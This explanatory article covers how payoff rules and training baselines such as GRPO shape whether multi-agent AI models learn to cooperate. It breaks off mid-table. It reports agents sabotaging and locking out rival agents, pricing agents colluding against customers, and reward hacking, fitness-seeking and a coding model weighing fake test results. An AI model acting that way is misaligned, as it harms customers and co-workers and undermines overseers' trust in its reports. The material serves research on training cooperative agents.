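# How payoff structure in multi-agent training shapes the cooperative dispositions of AI models

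## Payoffs, games and what counts as a cooperative disposition

In multi-agent training, an AI model learns in an environment with other agents, so its payoff depends on their actions as well as its own. The payoff structure is the rule that sets each agent's payoff for every combination of actions. Two agents may compete for a fixed prize, share a single team score, or bargain over a surplus that both lose if they fail to agree, and each of these rules favours different behaviour. A cooperative disposition is a tendency to act for joint benefit that appears outside the situations used in training. Developers set the payoff structure directly but can influence the disposition only through training, and finding out how far the payoffs shape it takes experiments as well as game theory.

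### Environments, rewards and policies

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. An agent acts in an environment, which can be a board game, a simulated market or a code repository with a set of tests. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment and takes an action, and it receives a reward, which is simply a number. The agent's policy is its rule for acting: for each state, a probability for each available action. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning*, give the standard objective, which is to find the policy that maximises the expected sum of discounted rewards:

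E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

Here R₀, R₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

For a language model, the state is the text so far, an action is the next piece of text (a message, a line of code, a call to a tool), and the policy is the network itself. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to make the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. When the score depends only on what the model did, two models that cooperate for different reasons earn the same reward.

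Adding a second agent makes each agent's reward depend on the joint action, the combination of all agents' actions. If the other agent is also learning, the environment keeps changing from the learner's point of view, which Du and colleagues call non-stationarity. A policy that once earned high rewards may now earn low ones because the co-player (any other agent in the environment, partner or opponent) has adapted to it.

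Self-play is training a model against or alongside copies of itself. Every player uses the same network, so each update also changes the co-players. The method needs no human partners and provides co-players of matched strength at every stage. But a model trained only with its own copies learns what works with players that behave as it does, and other players may behave differently.

### Three payoff structures

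In the tables below, one player (Row) picks a row and the other (Column) picks a column. Each cell gives Row's earnings first and Column's second.

A payoff structure is constant-sum when the agents' earnings always add to the same total, so one agent gains only what another loses. If the total is zero, the game is zero-sum. In matching pennies, the smallest example, each player shows a coin. Row wins if the coins match, and Column wins if they differ.

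| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

A Nash equilibrium, or simply an equilibrium, is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. No cell of this table qualifies, because in every cell the loser would do better by turning the coin over. In equilibrium, each player instead chooses at random. Suppose Column shows heads with probability q. Row then earns q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 on average from heads and 1 − 2q from tails. Heads is better for Row when q is above one half, tails is better when q is below it, and the two are equally good when q is exactly one half. The same reasoning applies to Column, so in equilibrium both players show heads half the time and average zero.

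If either player departs from that mixture, the other can profit. For example, if Row shows heads 60% of the time, Column can play tails every time and gain an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per round. This gain is Row's exploitability, the amount a co-player can take by playing against a known strategy. Cooperation cannot benefit both players in this game, because they never both prefer one outcome to another.

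This is not true with three or more players, since two of them can ally against another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Agents*, a teaching unit on agent design, illustrates this with Diplomacy, a board game of alliances that is zero-sum as a whole but contains mixed-motive games throughout.

A mixed-motive structure is one in which the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma, where each player can cooperate or defect:

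| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it earns more than cooperation whatever the other player does. The same reasoning applies to Column, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single round. The pair earns 2 in total from mutual defection, against 6 from mutual cooperation. Du and colleagues use the term social dilemma for situations like this, where individual and collective rationality conflict.

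Some mixed-motive games have no dominant strategy. The Cooperative AI Foundation uses the example of Bach or Stravinsky, in which two friends want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers. Meeting at Bach gives a payoff of 2 to the friend who prefers Bach and 1 to the other, meeting at Stravinsky reverses those payoffs, and going separately gives both zero. Both meetings are equilibria, but each friend prefers a different one. The game also shows why it matters whether a co-player is still learning. If the friend who prefers Stravinsky always chooses it, a co-player who is still learning is never rewarded for choosing Bach and drifts towards Stravinsky. If the co-player always chooses Bach regardless, the friend who insists on Stravinsky gets zero every time.

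In a common-payoff structure, all agents receive the same reward. A pure coordination game is a minimal case:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Neither action dominates, because each player does best by matching the other. Both-left and both-right are equilibria with equal payoffs. A third equilibrium is for both players to toss coins, which gives an average payoff of one half. The players' interests never conflict, but they can still fail to coordinate because the payoffs don't favor either side. Suppose two models each learn by self-play, and one settles on left while the other settles on right. Each gets the full payoff when playing with its own copies, but they get nothing when playing with each other, even though neither is hostile.

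Du and colleagues follow common usage in calling the common-payoff case "cooperative" and the zero-sum case "competitive". These terms can mislead because they describe the reward rule rather than the agents' dispositions. An agent in a "cooperative" environment may have no inclination to help others once its reward stops depending on theirs.

### Four things called cooperation

Studies of cooperation in AI models often measure one of four things and discuss another. The first is coordination skill, the ability to divide work, predict what a partner will do and avoid collisions. The second is cooperative behaviour inside the training game, meaning the actions the trained policy takes there. The third is a cooperative disposition, which requires the behaviour to carry over to games, framings or partners absent from training. The fourth is a terminal preference about others' outcomes, which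 can be benevolent or spiteful and means the agent cares about another's gain or loss for its own sake.

Skill is the easiest to isolate, because agents on a team with one goal have no reason to hold back. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of 10 to 80 Claude agents building a computer game together in a shared code repository for 12 hours. Agents running the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models proposed many conflicting changes, few of which reached the main version. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts, but mostly by staying out of one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on shared files and got their changes accepted. Because all the agents had the same task, these differences are little evidence of how any of the models would treat an agent with different interests.

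A second experiment by Anthropic created that conflict. Three copies of one model were each told to move the same software to a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. All the models tested soon assumed that they were being deliberately obstructed and began to sabotage their rivals. Of 120 runs with Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, whereas most runs with the two oldest models ended by force or never settled. But the more capable Mythos models often locked the other agents out before making peace, and Anthropic concluded that prosocial behaviour does not simply rise with capability. A high truce rate is also hard to interpret as evidence of a cooperative disposition, because it may reflect goodwill, better negotiation, or the ease of being generous to a rival that has already lost access.

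Anthropic made a related distinction about how agents handle unreliable information. Its models understood in the abstract that sources have their own incentives, but lacked "a disposition to act on that knowledge without prompting". A model can likewise understand cooperation without being inclined to cooperate.

Inferring a disposition from behaviour in the training game is the step most open to error. A model that cooperates in thousands of prisoner's dilemmas against its own copies may have learned to reciprocate, or it may equally have learned to pick whichever option is labelled "cooperate". Only changing the game can show which it learned, so benchmarks of cooperation vary the partner and the setting. According to Du and colleagues, an agent that copes with strangers has to reciprocate with like-minded partners and withstand attempts to exploit it. Conditional cooperation, which means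 cooperating only with those who cooperate, therefore counts as a cooperative disposition. An agent that cooperates with everyone earns 0 against every defector under the payoffs in the table above.

The term "cooperative agent" has no settled formal definition, and the Cooperative AI Foundation describes defining it as a matter of continuing research. The Foundation also points out that most people and companies would probably choose an assistant that negotiates good terms for them over one that always puts the common good first. A useful definition therefore has to allow for an agent that bargains hard on someone's behalf and still avoids outcomes that are worse for everybody.

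### Cooperation as evidence of motive

Cooperation can distinguish a selfish agent from one that cares about others only when defecting would earn the agent more. In the coordination game, both kinds of agent try to match their partner, so a perfect score is good evidence of skill but no evidence about motive. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the two kinds act differently. Cooperating lowers Row's payoff by 2 if Column cooperates and by 1 if Column defects, and it raises Column's payoff by 3 or 4 respectively. If an agent knowingly accepts that loss and can gain nothing from it later, its own payoff does not explain its choice.

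Cooperation is much weaker evidence of a cooperative disposition when the game is repeated. Suppose that after each round another follows with probability p, and that the co-player cooperates until the first defection and then always defects. Constant cooperation earns 3 per round, or 3/(1 − p) in expectation. Defecting from the start earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, or 5 + p/(1 − p) in expectation. Cooperation earns at least as much when p is one half or more. Even an entirely selfish agent will therefore cooperate with such a partner if it expects the game to last more than two rounds on average.

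Something close to this happened in a pricing game run by Anthropic. Three to eight agents sold goods bought at identical wholesale prices, and each tried to maximise its own profit. Given a private channel, they began to collude almost at once and had agreed on explicit price floors by the third round. Without a channel, they used the public listings to match one another's prices to the penny. The sellers cooperated with each other at their customers' expense, and self-interest is enough to explain it.

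Evaluators have to rule out other explanations before attributing an agent's cooperation to a cooperative motive. The agent may be following an instruction to be fair, may not have understood that defection would give it a higher payoff, or may suspect that it is being tested. If its partner is a copy that will reason its way to the same choice, a selfish agent might cooperate because the only realistic outcomes are mutual cooperation, worth 3 each, and mutual defection, worth 1 each, though philosophers dispute whether that argument is sound. A single defection is also weak evidence of motive. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which left them all worse off. Anthropic attributed this to the agents' similarity.

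### Why developers now train models together

For some years the question mattered mainly to researchers who trained small networks on games. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (August 2025) argued that this would change. Agents working in parallel can try different strategies, finish sooner and avoid overloading a single model's memory. Epoch AI's main example was Anthropic's Claude Research, in which a lead agent hands searches to others, and which outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal test. At the time, developers coordinated agents with elaborate prompts that fixed each agent's role and even the number of agents. Epoch AI expected training to replace those prompts, much as it had replaced prompts telling models to think step by step, and expected major announcements within a year or two.

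Epoch AI cautioned that teams cost more and that many tasks may not split cleanly, and it was much less sure what would happen once agents from rival companies met. Its headline figure also compares unequal budgets, since the Claude Research team used 3.75 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as the single agent. A later comparison by Anthropic suggests that coordination may add less than parallel work does. In the code that both searched, a coordinated group of agents found about as many security flaws per token as agents working separately. The group found many more flaws elsewhere by choosing for itself where to look.

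The forecast about training has held up. In February 2026 the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, described reinforcement learning for an orchestrator, a model that creates subagents and assigns them parts of a task. The reward was

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

where r_perf scores the final result, r_parallel encourages the creation of subagents and r_finish rewards subtasks that the subagents complete. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, which leaves only the result. Moonshot kept the subagents frozen, because a correct answer does not prove that every subagent did well and a wrong one does not prove that all of them failed. Only the delegator learns, then, and in game terms this is closer to one agent with clever tools than to a team. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *General learned delegation by clones*, went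 further towards a true common payoff: their model learns to launch copies of itself, with shared weights and one reward for the whole task.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey with an early May cutoff, found that Kimi was the only industrial system it covered whose developer had publicly disclosed training an orchestrator with reinforcement learning. OpenAI and Anthropic had not published the training recipes behind Codex and Claude Code, their coding products that run several agents. OpenAI confirmed in August 2026 that it trains its frontier models to delegate to subagents and communicate with them through an official collaboration tool, although *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that most training keeps agents apart.

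In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation from the same month, Anderson thought it likely that Anthropic trains subagents in a similar way, but had no confirmation. As far as he could tell from public information, subagent training was the only multi-agent training at the frontier developers. He expected more complex forms to follow as tasks grow, including training that rewards agents for their individual contribution to a group and training in open competition. In either case, a model could gain at a co-player's expense, which it cannot do when it is rewarded only for the team's result.

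## How a payoff rule becomes a training signal

Payoffs affect a model only through the training algorithm, which computes each agent's reward from the agents' payoffs, subtracts a baseline, and adjusts the network according to the difference. Each of these steps can change which behaviour is reinforced, so a developer who builds a mixed-motive environment can end up training on a constant-sum one.

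### One update, step by step

Suppose a model plays both sides of a single-round prisoner's dilemma and currently cooperates half the time. As before, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

Training starts with a batch of games in which the four outcomes come up equally often, so Row earns an average of (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25, which can serve as the baseline. Row's advantage in a game is its reward minus the baseline. The advantage is +0.75 when both players cooperate, −2.25 when only Row cooperates, +2.75 when only Row defects and −1.25 when both defect. The algorithm then makes actions with positive advantages more likely and actions with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

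The model learns to defect, even though mutual cooperation has a positive advantage here and mutual defection a negative one. This is because the update changes the probability of Row's own action and treats Column's as given. Averaged over Column's choices, cooperating has an advantage of −0.75 and defecting has one of +0.75. Defecting also earns more at any other starting point. If the model cooperates with probability q, cooperating earns 3q on average and defecting earns 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q. Defecting is ahead by 1 + q, so each update makes cooperation rarer.

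In symbols, the change to the network's parameters is proportional to the average, over all the games in the batch, of

(R − b) · ∇ log π(a)

Here R is the reward, b is the baseline, π(a) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took, and ∇ log π(a) is the direction in which to move the parameters to raise that probability. *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training models on machine-written games, states that b must not depend on the agent's own actions in that game. Such a baseline makes the estimate less noisy. It doesn't change the estimate's average, because changing the reward of every action by the same amount favours none of them.

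### The weight on a co-player's payoff

A developer can change what the agents learn without touching the rules of the game, by letting part of the co-player's payoff into the reward:

training reward = own payoff + w × co-player's payoff

The reward-sharing weight w is −1 when the reward is purely relative, 0 when it is purely individual and +1 when it is the sum of both payoffs. At +1 both players receive the same reward, so this is a common-payoff game. Row's reward in the prisoner's dilemma depends on w as follows.

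| w | Both cooperate | Only Row cooperates | Only Row defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −5 | 5 | 0 |
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| ½ | 4.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 1.5 |
| +1 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

Against a cooperator, Row gets 3 + 3w by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so cooperation is better when w exceeds 2/3. Against a defector, Row gets 5w by cooperating and 1 + w by defecting, so cooperation is better when w exceeds 1/4. Cooperation is therefore dominant only when w exceeds 2/3. If a developer counts the co-player's payoff at half the value of the agent's own (w = 1/2), the agent still does better by defecting against a cooperator.

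When w is between 1/4 and 2/3, the best reply is to do the opposite of whatever the co-player does. Two separately trained agents can settle into a pattern where one always cooperates and the other always defects. A model in self-play that cannot tell which player it is settles on a mixture of cooperating and defecting. If the co-player cooperates with probability q, cooperating earns (4w − 1) − q(1 + w) more than defecting, and this advantage falls to zero at q = (4w − 1)/(1 + w). With w at one half, training stops changing the model when it cooperates in two thirds of its games. That rate is the equilibrium of the reward, though an evaluator might mistake it for a sign of unfinished training.

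At w = −1, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both earn zero. The 4 points that the pair gains in total by cooperating are missing from the training signal, so exploration cannot lead the model to them. The incentive to defect also grows. Defecting gains Row 1 or 2 points with individual rewards, depending on what Column does, and 5 points either way with relative rewards.

At the other end of the scale, w = +1, cooperating with a defector earns 5 and defecting against it earns 2, so the signal rewards an agent for letting itself be exploited. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained language models on the sum of both players' rewards and found that selfish agents exploited them easily.

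The thresholds depend on the payoffs, so a value of w that works in one environment may fail in another. In general, the payoffs are c for mutual cooperation, d for mutual defection, t for defecting alone and s for cooperating alone. Cooperation beats defection against a cooperator when w exceeds (t − c)/(c − s), and against a defector when w exceeds (d − s)/(t − d). If the lone defector earned 4 instead of 5, both thresholds would be 1/3, and a weight of one half would then be enough.

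### Group relative policy optimization

Language-model developers usually calculate the baseline from a group of the model's answers to the same problem. The best-known method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. Earlier methods trained a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward to expect, but GRPO does not use a critic. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's mean score, according to the introductory guide from Thinking Machines, a company that sells access to model-training tools.

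Suppose a model tries a programming problem four times and passes once. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25, and the advantages are 0.75 for the success and −0.25 for each failure. Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, here 0.43, which gives about 1.73 and −0.58. According to *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026), this division has repeatedly made training more stable, though the reason was long unclear. If all four attempts get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

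Including an attempt's own reward in the group mean only shrinks the training step, though it seems to break the condition on baselines. With K attempts, the reward minus the group mean equals (K − 1)/K times the difference between the reward and the mean reward of the other attempts. That second mean is a valid baseline because the attempts are independent, meaning that nothing the model writes in one answer can change the score of another.

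### When the baseline changes the game

With several agents, the developer has to decide whose rewards go into the group. Suppose the group consists of the two players of one episode, with rewards r₁ and r₂. The first player's advantage is

r₁ − (r₁ + r₂)/2 = (r₁ − r₂)/2

and the second player's is the same number with the opposite sign. The two advantages always add to zero, so the agents are training on a constant-sum reward whatever game they were playing. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both give an advantage of zero, and defecting alone gives 2.5. This is the row for w = −1 in the table, cut in half. The baseline has broken the condition, because Row's action affects Column's reward and Column's reward is now part of Row's baseline.

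Raising w does not fix this. If each player's reward is its own payoff plus w times the other player's, half the difference between the rewards is (1 − w)/2 times the difference between the payoffs. As w rises, the signal weakens but stays competitive for every w below 1. At w = +1 it is zero in every game, so a team that shares one reward and then compares its own members learns nothing. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels this weakening. With two players, the advantages become +1 for whoever earned more and −1 for the other, so a run with w set to 0.9 trains on the same numbers as a run with w set to 0.

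Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove the general version in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*. Subtracting the mean reward of a group of K has the same average effect as training each member on its own reward plus −1/(K − 1) times the reward of each other member. That weight is −1 for a group of two and −1/7 for a group of eight, and it approaches zero as groups grow but stays negative. Their groups consist of several answers to one prompt, with rewards that depend on the whole group, such as a bonus for differing from the other answers. They show that the mathematics is the same as for self-play in a K-player game, so the result applies equally to agents in an episode.

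In one of their experiments, Gao and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model to answer survey questions as a randomly chosen adult from a given country. The reward was highest when the model's answers were spread in the same proportions as the real respondents'. Part of the reward was a penalty for giving the same answer as another member of the group. In a group of two, both members receive the same penalty, so it cancels when GRPO takes the difference between their rewards. The model collapsed onto the majority answer, and its squared error rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49. With groups of four or eight, the error ended at about 0.18. When Gao and colleagues corrected the weight to +1, by crediting each answer with the change it caused in the group's mean reward, the error fell to about 0.08 at every group size. These experiments did not involve a social dilemma, but the theory's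 predictions of how concentrated the trained models' answers would become had a correlation of 0.995 with the results, which is good reason to trust the theory elsewhere.

A developer could make the same mistake in a multi-agent environment with ordinary tools. In *tinker_cookbook.rl.EnvGroupBuilder*, part of a public training toolkit from Thinking Machines, a group can be either a set of attempts at a single-agent task or the set of players in a multi-agent environment. Algorithms like GRPO centre the rewards by subtracting the group's average from each one. This is harmless in a zero-sum game, where the players' rewards already average zero. But a developer who put the two players of a prisoner's dilemma into one group and left the centring on would train them to beat each other.

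Even in a zero-sum game, grouping both roles' scores together can cancel the training signal. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) proves this only for a model that writes one answer covering both roles. If the grader scores that answer r as Row and −r as Column within the same group, it receives two opposite advantages that cancel exactly, so the model learns nothing about strategy. Using a separate group for each role avoids the problem.

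### How published methods choose the comparison

Comparing a seat's reward only with that same seat's other rewards solves the problem. If the baseline for Row comes from Row's rewards in other games, nothing Row does in the present game can change it, and w keeps the value the developer chose. Gao and colleagues confirm that multi-agent versions of GRPO avoid the tournament effect when their baselines come from independent episodes. Most published methods use such baselines, although their developers usually adopted them to reduce noise.

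*SPIRAL*, a system for self-play on zero-sum text games by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, keeps a running average for every combination of game G and role p. After each game, it updates the average and subtracts it:

b(G,p) ← αb(G,p) + (1 − α)R, then A = R − b(G,p)

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the average moves. They call this role-conditioned advantage estimation. It corrects for seats that are unequal from the start, like moving first in noughts and crosses. If the first player wins 60% of games and loses the rest, its average reward is 0.2 and the second player's is −0.2. A win then counts for about 0.8 in the first seat and 1.2 in the second, where it is harder to get. Without the separate averages, Liu and colleagues report, models stopped writing out their reasoning after about 200 training steps.

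A running average needs many plays of each game, but *GAMESMITH* has 336 variants, each played only a few times in a training run. Li and colleagues therefore combine two estimates of what a seat should earn. The first is the seat's average earnings in the other plays of the same game in the current batch. The second is a prediction based on the game's rules and size, fitted to earlier batches. Their main runs weight the two estimates equally when there are five plays of a game.

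Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MARSHAL*, train one model on both competitive and cooperative games. They start from a naive extension of GRPO that pools the results of all players across many plays of a game. The distortion is much milder than in a group made of one episode's players. With eight plays of a two-player game in the pool, the co-player supplies only one of the fifteen other rewards, so the implied w is −1/15. Yuan and colleagues were concerned that a shared baseline suits neither role when the roles have different prospects, so they split the pool by role and subtract each role's own mean. They also scaled the rewards so that no game would dominate the updates. Their card game Mini Hanabi gives up to 4 points and noughts and crosses gives 1, which they doubled, among other adjustments.

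Piche and colleagues go further in making the comparison fair. Their method, multi-agent GRPO, plays K complete games from the same random seed, so that every game in the group has the same hidden hands and item values. The advantage of agent i at turn t of game k is its return from that turn on, minus the average return of the same agent from the same turn in the other games:

Aᵢ(k) = Gᵢ(k) − (1/(K − 1)) · Σ Gᵢ(m), summed over all m ≠ k

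where G is the discounted sum of later rewards. The shared seed keeps a lucky deal from passing for a good decision. Sampling several continuations from every turn would give a closer comparison, but each conversation soon becomes unique and the cost grows too fast. Taking the baseline away stalled learning in a negotiation game with private information, as Piche and colleagues found. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar design for the board game Diplomacy, with 16 games per group and one random seed for the other players in each group.

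When a team shares a single reward, training has to compare whole attempts by the team. According to *MAS-OPD* (2026), the method MAGRPO samples several complete attempts, subtracts their mean return from the return of each, and gives every agent in an attempt the same advantage. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to organisations of up to nine agents, consisting of a chief executive and the specialists it hires. It compares 16 attempts at a task and applies one advantage to all the text the agents wrote in an attempt. Because the payoff is shared, an agent that did nothing gets as much credit as the one that solved the problem. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* lists free-riding as a problem that MAGRPO does not directly address.

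The *Avalon-M1* reward also contains terms unrelated to the task's own payoff. Zarov and colleagues subtract a penalty when an organisation hires fewer agents than its budget allows, because they want the model to practise working in a group. A model trained this way delegates partly because the reward favours delegation itself, which anyone studying its preference for teamwork would need to take into account.

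Teams whose members act at different times face another difficulty. An agent that steps in mainly when earlier attempts have failed will have a lower average reward than the team as a whole. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, show that a team-wide baseline then inflates the squared size of that agent's updates by roughly

(σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²)/σ²

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the team's rewards, and μₖ and σₖ are those of the rewards in the steps where agent k acts. Suppose the team succeeds in 90% of attempts, but the steps where agent k acts belong to successful attempts only half the time. The factor is then (0.25 + 0.16)/0.09, or about 4.6. Feng and colleagues give each agent its own mean and standard deviation, which largely eliminated the sudden spikes in their training runs. The change concerns stability only, since the agents still share a single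 reward.

### Selection on relative performance

Constant-sum pressure can also come from outside the update rule. Developers often train several versions of an agent and keep the ones that do best, and their selection criterion is itself a payoff rule.

Suppose ten agents each play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against every other agent. Nine play tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move, and one always defects. Two tit-for-tat players earn 30 points each when they meet. The defector earns 14 points from each of its matches, and its opponent earns 9. In total, each tit-for-tat player collects 249 points and the defector collects 126. A developer who keeps the agents with the highest totals will discard the defector. A developer who ranks the agents by matches won will keep it, because it won all nine of its matches and no tit-for-tat player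 won any.

Totals also become a relative measure when agents compete for a limited number of places. Suppose selection depends on how far an agent's total exceeds the average of the N − 1 others, and an action lowers the agent's total by 1 point and a single rival's by h points. The action improves the agent's standing if h is greater than N − 1, so the rival must lose more than 1 point in a population of two and more than 10 in a population of eleven. An action that hurts all the rivals at once improves the agent's standing whenever each of them loses more than the agent does, however large the population. Gao and colleagues trace the idea to evolutionary biology, where Hamilton in 1970 and Schaffer in 1988 showed that selection in small populations can favour spite. Economists have made a similar point about firms that promote whoever outperforms their colleagues.

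Relative rewards encourage an agent to harm others only when it can affect their results, as it can in a market, a negotiation or a shared code repository. Many graders compare two answers and reward the better one, which Thinking Machines describes as a zero-sum game between the answers. But a model without access to the other answer can win only by writing a better one.

### What independent learners leave out

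Even with a sound baseline and no selection, the usual update leaves out how a change in the model affects the other player's actions. Li and colleagues describe the standard practice in self-play, in which the algorithm treats each seat in turn as the learner and holds the other player's actions fixed, as though they were part of the environment. When the same model occupies both seats, this can lower the model's own average payoff. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, a model that cooperates with probability q earns 1 + 3q − q² per player on average. This average rises steadily from 1 at q = 0 to 3 at q = 1. Yet each update lowers q, because defection earns more for either seat when the other's actions are held fixed.

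The update also leaves out the effect of an agent's behaviour on what its co-player learns next. Write V₁(θ₁, θ₂) for the first agent's expected return, given the parameters of both agents. Independent learning moves θ₁ in the direction that raises V₁ while θ₂ stays where it is. But the second agent trains on the games they play together, so its next change, Δθ₂, depends on θ₁ too. The full effect of θ₁ on the first agent's return after that change is

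∂V₁/∂θ₁ + (∂Δθ₂/∂θ₁) · ∂V₁/∂θ₂

and independent learners follow only the first term.

Suppose the co-player is still learning and currently cooperates. Defecting against it earns 5 instead of 3, so defection gets a positive advantage in the current batch. If the co-player learns from this to defect, both players will later earn 1 each instead of the 3 they would have earned by cooperating. That loss appears only in later batches, after the baseline has also fallen, and it isn't counted in the advantages of the earlier defections.

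An ordinary learner does take retaliation within an episode into account. If its co-player already answers defection with defection, defecting lowers the learner's return in the same game. Learning to retaliate in the first place is harder. An agent that begins to punish defectors benefits mainly once its co-players have learned to avoid the punishment, and independent updates give it no credit for influencing what they learn. Piche and colleagues found that independent learning led every language model they tested to greedy play. Methods that account for this influence date from 2018, when Foerster and colleagues introduced LOLA, but the computing resources LOLA needs grow with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for large language models.

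## How a rewarded strategy can become a lasting trait

A training update makes the actions from high-scoring games more likely, but many of those actions have no use outside the game. A rewarded strategy can carry over only if training strengthens something in the network that also operates in other settings. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) defines a cognitive pattern as a computation inside a model that influences its actions and that particular contexts can activate. Training selects among these patterns, which gain or lose influence depending on how well the actions they help produce are rewarded.

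Several patterns can lead to the same action. Suppose a model wins an auction game by pushing its rival into paying a ruinous price. Its bids might come from a habit tied to the wording of the prompt, a preference for the rival to lose, an imitation of a ruthless trader, or a calculation of what the grader will score highly. The reward depends only on the bids, so it is the same in each case, even though these patterns would produce very different behaviour outside the auction.

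### How unrewarded traits spread

Training can even strengthen a trait that did nothing to earn the reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give a formula for this. Each response gets a trait score s, for example 1 if a negotiating message belittles the co-player and 0 if it doesn't. T is the average score over all the model's responses, and ω is the factor by which one update multiplies the probability of a given response. The update then changes T by

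ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω · Δs]

The covariance is positive when the update makes responses that show the trait more likely. The other term covers changes in the trait score of the same response after the update, which can happen when researchers measure the trait from the network's internal activity. This term is zero for a trait visible in the text, such as belittling, because the same message gets the same score whichever version of the model wrote it. Biologists know the formula as the Price equation, which describes how a trait's average changes from one generation to the next.

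Suppose the model belittles its co-player in 20% of games. Training doesn't reward belittling itself, but it does reward hard bargaining, which belittling often accompanies. If an update multiplies the probability of games with belittling by 1.2 on average, the covariance between belittling and the multiplier is 0.2 × 1.2 − 0.2 = 0.04, so the rate of belittling rises from 20% to 24%.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a language model with half a billion parameters, which they trained to answer arithmetic questions. Most prompts included another person's suggested answer, but the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They then measured how far wrong suggestions pulled the model's answers. The sum of the covariances over 100 updates closely matched the measured change in this pull. Because the equation is true by definition, the experiment mainly showed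 that researchers can estimate its terms from samples. The equation also takes ω as given. In a game absent from training, ω depends on how far the update carries over to that game, and theories of what the model has learned give different predictions about this.

### Four accounts of what the model keeps

On the most modest account, the model keeps a narrow habit tied to superficial features of the game. In a well-known case, an agent earned its reward by collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run right whether or not the coin was there. A language model might likewise learn to choose whatever the prompt labels "option B". Such a habit should fade when the wording changes.

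A second possibility is that the model learns a proxy goal, meaning an aim that coincided with reward in training. In a two-player constant-sum game, lowering the other player's score is a perfect proxy for reward. A model that learned this goal would keep lowering others' scores even in games where doing so lowers its own.

Training might instead shift the character the model plays. Language models learn from text by and about many kinds of people, and rewarding ruthless moves could make a ruthless character more likely everywhere, even in conversations that involve no game. There is some evidence that rewarding good traits can have similarly broad effects. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) repeated an OpenAI study that rewarded traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios. Its 20-billion-parameter model improved in domains absent from training and on general alignment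 benchmarks, and was less affected by prompts that pushed it towards a bad persona. But two other models gave much weaker results, which Samyani and Jozdien attribute mainly to the quality of their training data and to newer models having less room to improve.

The last account is reward-seeking, in which the model represents its grader and does what it believes the grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking, where a model earns reward through actions its designers did not intend. Meinke (2026) points out in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* that either can occur without the other. A boat in a racing game that spins in circles to collect points is hacking its reward with no concept of a grader. A coding model that considers faking its test results, but decides against it because it thinks a grader would probably notice, is seeking reward while behaving as intended.

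Reward-seeking is a form of fitness-seeking, a term that *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses for motives centred on performing well in training and evaluation. One fitness-seeker may want a high score on the current task, another may want training to reinforce its current action, and a third may want developers to deploy it. Redwood Research considers all these goals plausible because they are simple and fit a wide range of training tasks. A model can also be partly fitness-seeking and otherwise benign.

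For a model trained to win constant-sum games, the accounts predict different results in four tests.

| What the model kept | Same game, new wording | New game where harming the co-player costs points | Conversation without a score | Model learns that the grader now rewards the joint total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
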